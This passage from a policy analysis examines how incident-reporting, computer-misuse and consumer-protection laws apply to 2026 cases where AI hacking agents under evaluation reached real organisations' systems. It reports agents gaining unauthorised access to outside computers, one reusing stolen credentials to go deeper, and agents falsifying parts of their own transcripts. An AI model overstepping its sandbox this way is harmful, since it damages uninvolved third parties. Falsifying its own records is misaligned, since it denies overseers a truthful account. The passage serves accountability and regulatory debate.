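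A company in this position has a reason to check before it writes, since a false alarm can send a victim's staff searching for an intruder who was never there. OpenAI had many cases to check and has now notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Still, the evaluator could send a provisional notice with the time, the affected system and the known actions, then follow it with a fuller account. A wrong first notice might waste a few days of the victim's time, but waiting a month would leave the weakness open to anyone else who finds it.

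### What the reporting laws cover

Australia had no AI incident law that set OpenAI a deadline. California, the European Union and New York have passed such laws, but their definitions of an incident mostly describe events much worse than those of 2026.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
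| EU AI Act, with the code of practice for general-purpose models | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" under the Act, and 2 to 15 days for a first report under the code |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |

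Mythos 5 published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, but the incident probably falls outside California's definition. It injured nobody, and the law limits "catastrophic risk" to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The deception category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but Mythos 5 was not trying to deceive Anthropic.

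OpenAI's Hugging Face case comes closer, because agents there falsified parts of their own transcripts. SB 53 excludes events during an evaluation only if the evaluation was designed to elicit such deception. ExploitGym tests hacking, so the exception may not apply. OpenAI could still argue that small attempts to alter a transcript don't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

It is less certain whether the package incident would have to be reported in Europe. A security company lost credentials, and the agent used them to get into more of the company's systems, which may or may not be "serious harm to property". The Act's definition doesn't mention cyberattacks, but the code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so its drafters evidently expected some breaches to meet the definition.

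It is also unclear whether the European rules apply to a test like this. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, but the code covers incidents over a model's whole life. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and its July post doesn't give a date for the package, so the test may have run before or after the release. Even if it ran before, a regulator could argue that a test connected to the public internet took place in real-world conditions. Anthropic could reply that it had set up a simulation.

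If the five-day limit applied and ran from 24 July, it would have expired on 29 July, a day before Anthropic told the public. New York's 72-hour limit would have expired on 27 July, the day Anthropic began notifying victims, although that law was not yet in force and probably wouldn't cover the package. In its post, Anthropic mentions notifying Irregular, the affected organisations and PyPI, but no government authority.

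All three laws place the duty on the developer, not on an outside evaluator such as Irregular or a government institute such as AISI. In AISI's July incident, any legal duty would therefore have fallen on Anthropic and OpenAI, which depended on AISI to tell them what their models had done. Until the law changes, developers can use their agreements with evaluators to set a deadline for notifying them of incidents, preferably one much shorter than the developer's own.

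Laws that define incidents by the damage done also miss attacks that, like the package, do little harm only by luck. A better rule would require a short first report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to an outside system. Regulators would receive more reports, many about minor events, but they would see the pattern before someone got hurt.

### Unauthorised access that nobody intended

Computer misuse laws mostly punish people who break in on purpose. The UK's Computer Misuse Act makes unauthorised access a crime only if a person intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorised. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also requires intentional access. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to prove that somebody at the developer or the evaluator had the required intent.

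If the evaluator in the Larkfield Seeds case honestly believed that the network was sealed, nobody intended to enter the seed merchant's computers, and it is hard to see who committed the offence. That would change if an employee watched the agent break into the real company and let the run continue, because a person would then have knowingly allowed the access. Giving a hacking agent open internet access lies somewhere between these cases. It may be careless, but carelessness alone is not normally enough under a law that requires intention.

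The Medicare case could have tested this reasoning, but nobody has brought it to court. Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026) relays a report by broadcaster ABC that OpenAI probably committed no crime under current Australian law. The Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Their statement doesn't settle whether the access was legal.

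Victims may also be able to sue for negligence, which doesn't require intention, but they would have to show that the evaluator was careless and that this caused their loss. Much of the proof would be in transcripts that the other side holds. Lowenstein Sandler's lawyers, who don't discuss criminal liability, advise companies to keep records that could identify an agent's activity and to check whether their contracts with AI suppliers require notice of incidents. Checking contracts helps a company that buys from a developer or testing firm, but not the seed merchant, which has no contract with either.

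The Australian government's rapid review of the Medicare breach proposed considering a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit a crime if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone intended the attack. As described, the offence covers only the developer. In AISI's incident, the institute chose to allow open internet access and wrote the prompt, so the offence would miss some of the people best placed to prevent the harm.

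### Where the official inquiries stand

Australia has run two inquiries, one by government agencies and one by a parliamentary committee. The committee sent early advice to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee asked for independent experts to work inside leading AI companies and report safety findings and incidents. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the agencies' rapid review but did not publish the review. It announced a safety regulator that could penalise companies for not reporting incidents quickly, and it plans to put the legislation to parliament in 2027.

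Some of the commitments are weaker than the announcement suggests. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the recommendation on incident reports asks the government only to "consider" making them mandatory and time-bound. David Shoebridge of the Greens called the package a surrender to the technology industry because the government only promises to consider the toughest measures. The government has at least gone further than the recommendation on reporting. The wording covers "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", which would include cases like the Medicare breach that do little damage.

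The committee's final report, with 46 recommendations, addresses companies' fear that reporting an incident will lead to a penalty. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, explains that regulators could not use information from certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, but could still investigate independently. This seems a sensible compromise if only companies that report on time are protected. Otherwise a company could wait to report until a victim was about to find out, and still be protected. The committee also wants clear reporting deadlines, but its recommendations don't change the law by themselves.

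The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). In mid-October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that they run to more than 50 pages each and cover past incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also plans to question senior executives under oath.

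The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the FTC is relying on its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. That law doesn't require proof that anyone meant to hack a company. But it doesn't fit these cases well, because most known victims were companies and software maintainers who had bought nothing from the developer. It might be easier to show that a developer misled its customers about safety.

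FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. He rejects blaming the agent, since people don't blame a tool for doing what someone told it to do. That comparison works for the decision to run a hacking test but is less convincing for the choice of victim, because the developers in Irregular's environments told the agents to attack fictional companies. A court would still have to decide how much care the developers owed to real companies.

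The investigation may also affect outside evaluators. An FTC official told Reuters that the agency planned to demand information from METR, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*. METR holds confidential material from several developers, and they might share less with it if they expect the FTC to obtain their records through METR. The FTC could reduce that risk by requesting the original records from the developers and asking METR only about its own findings.
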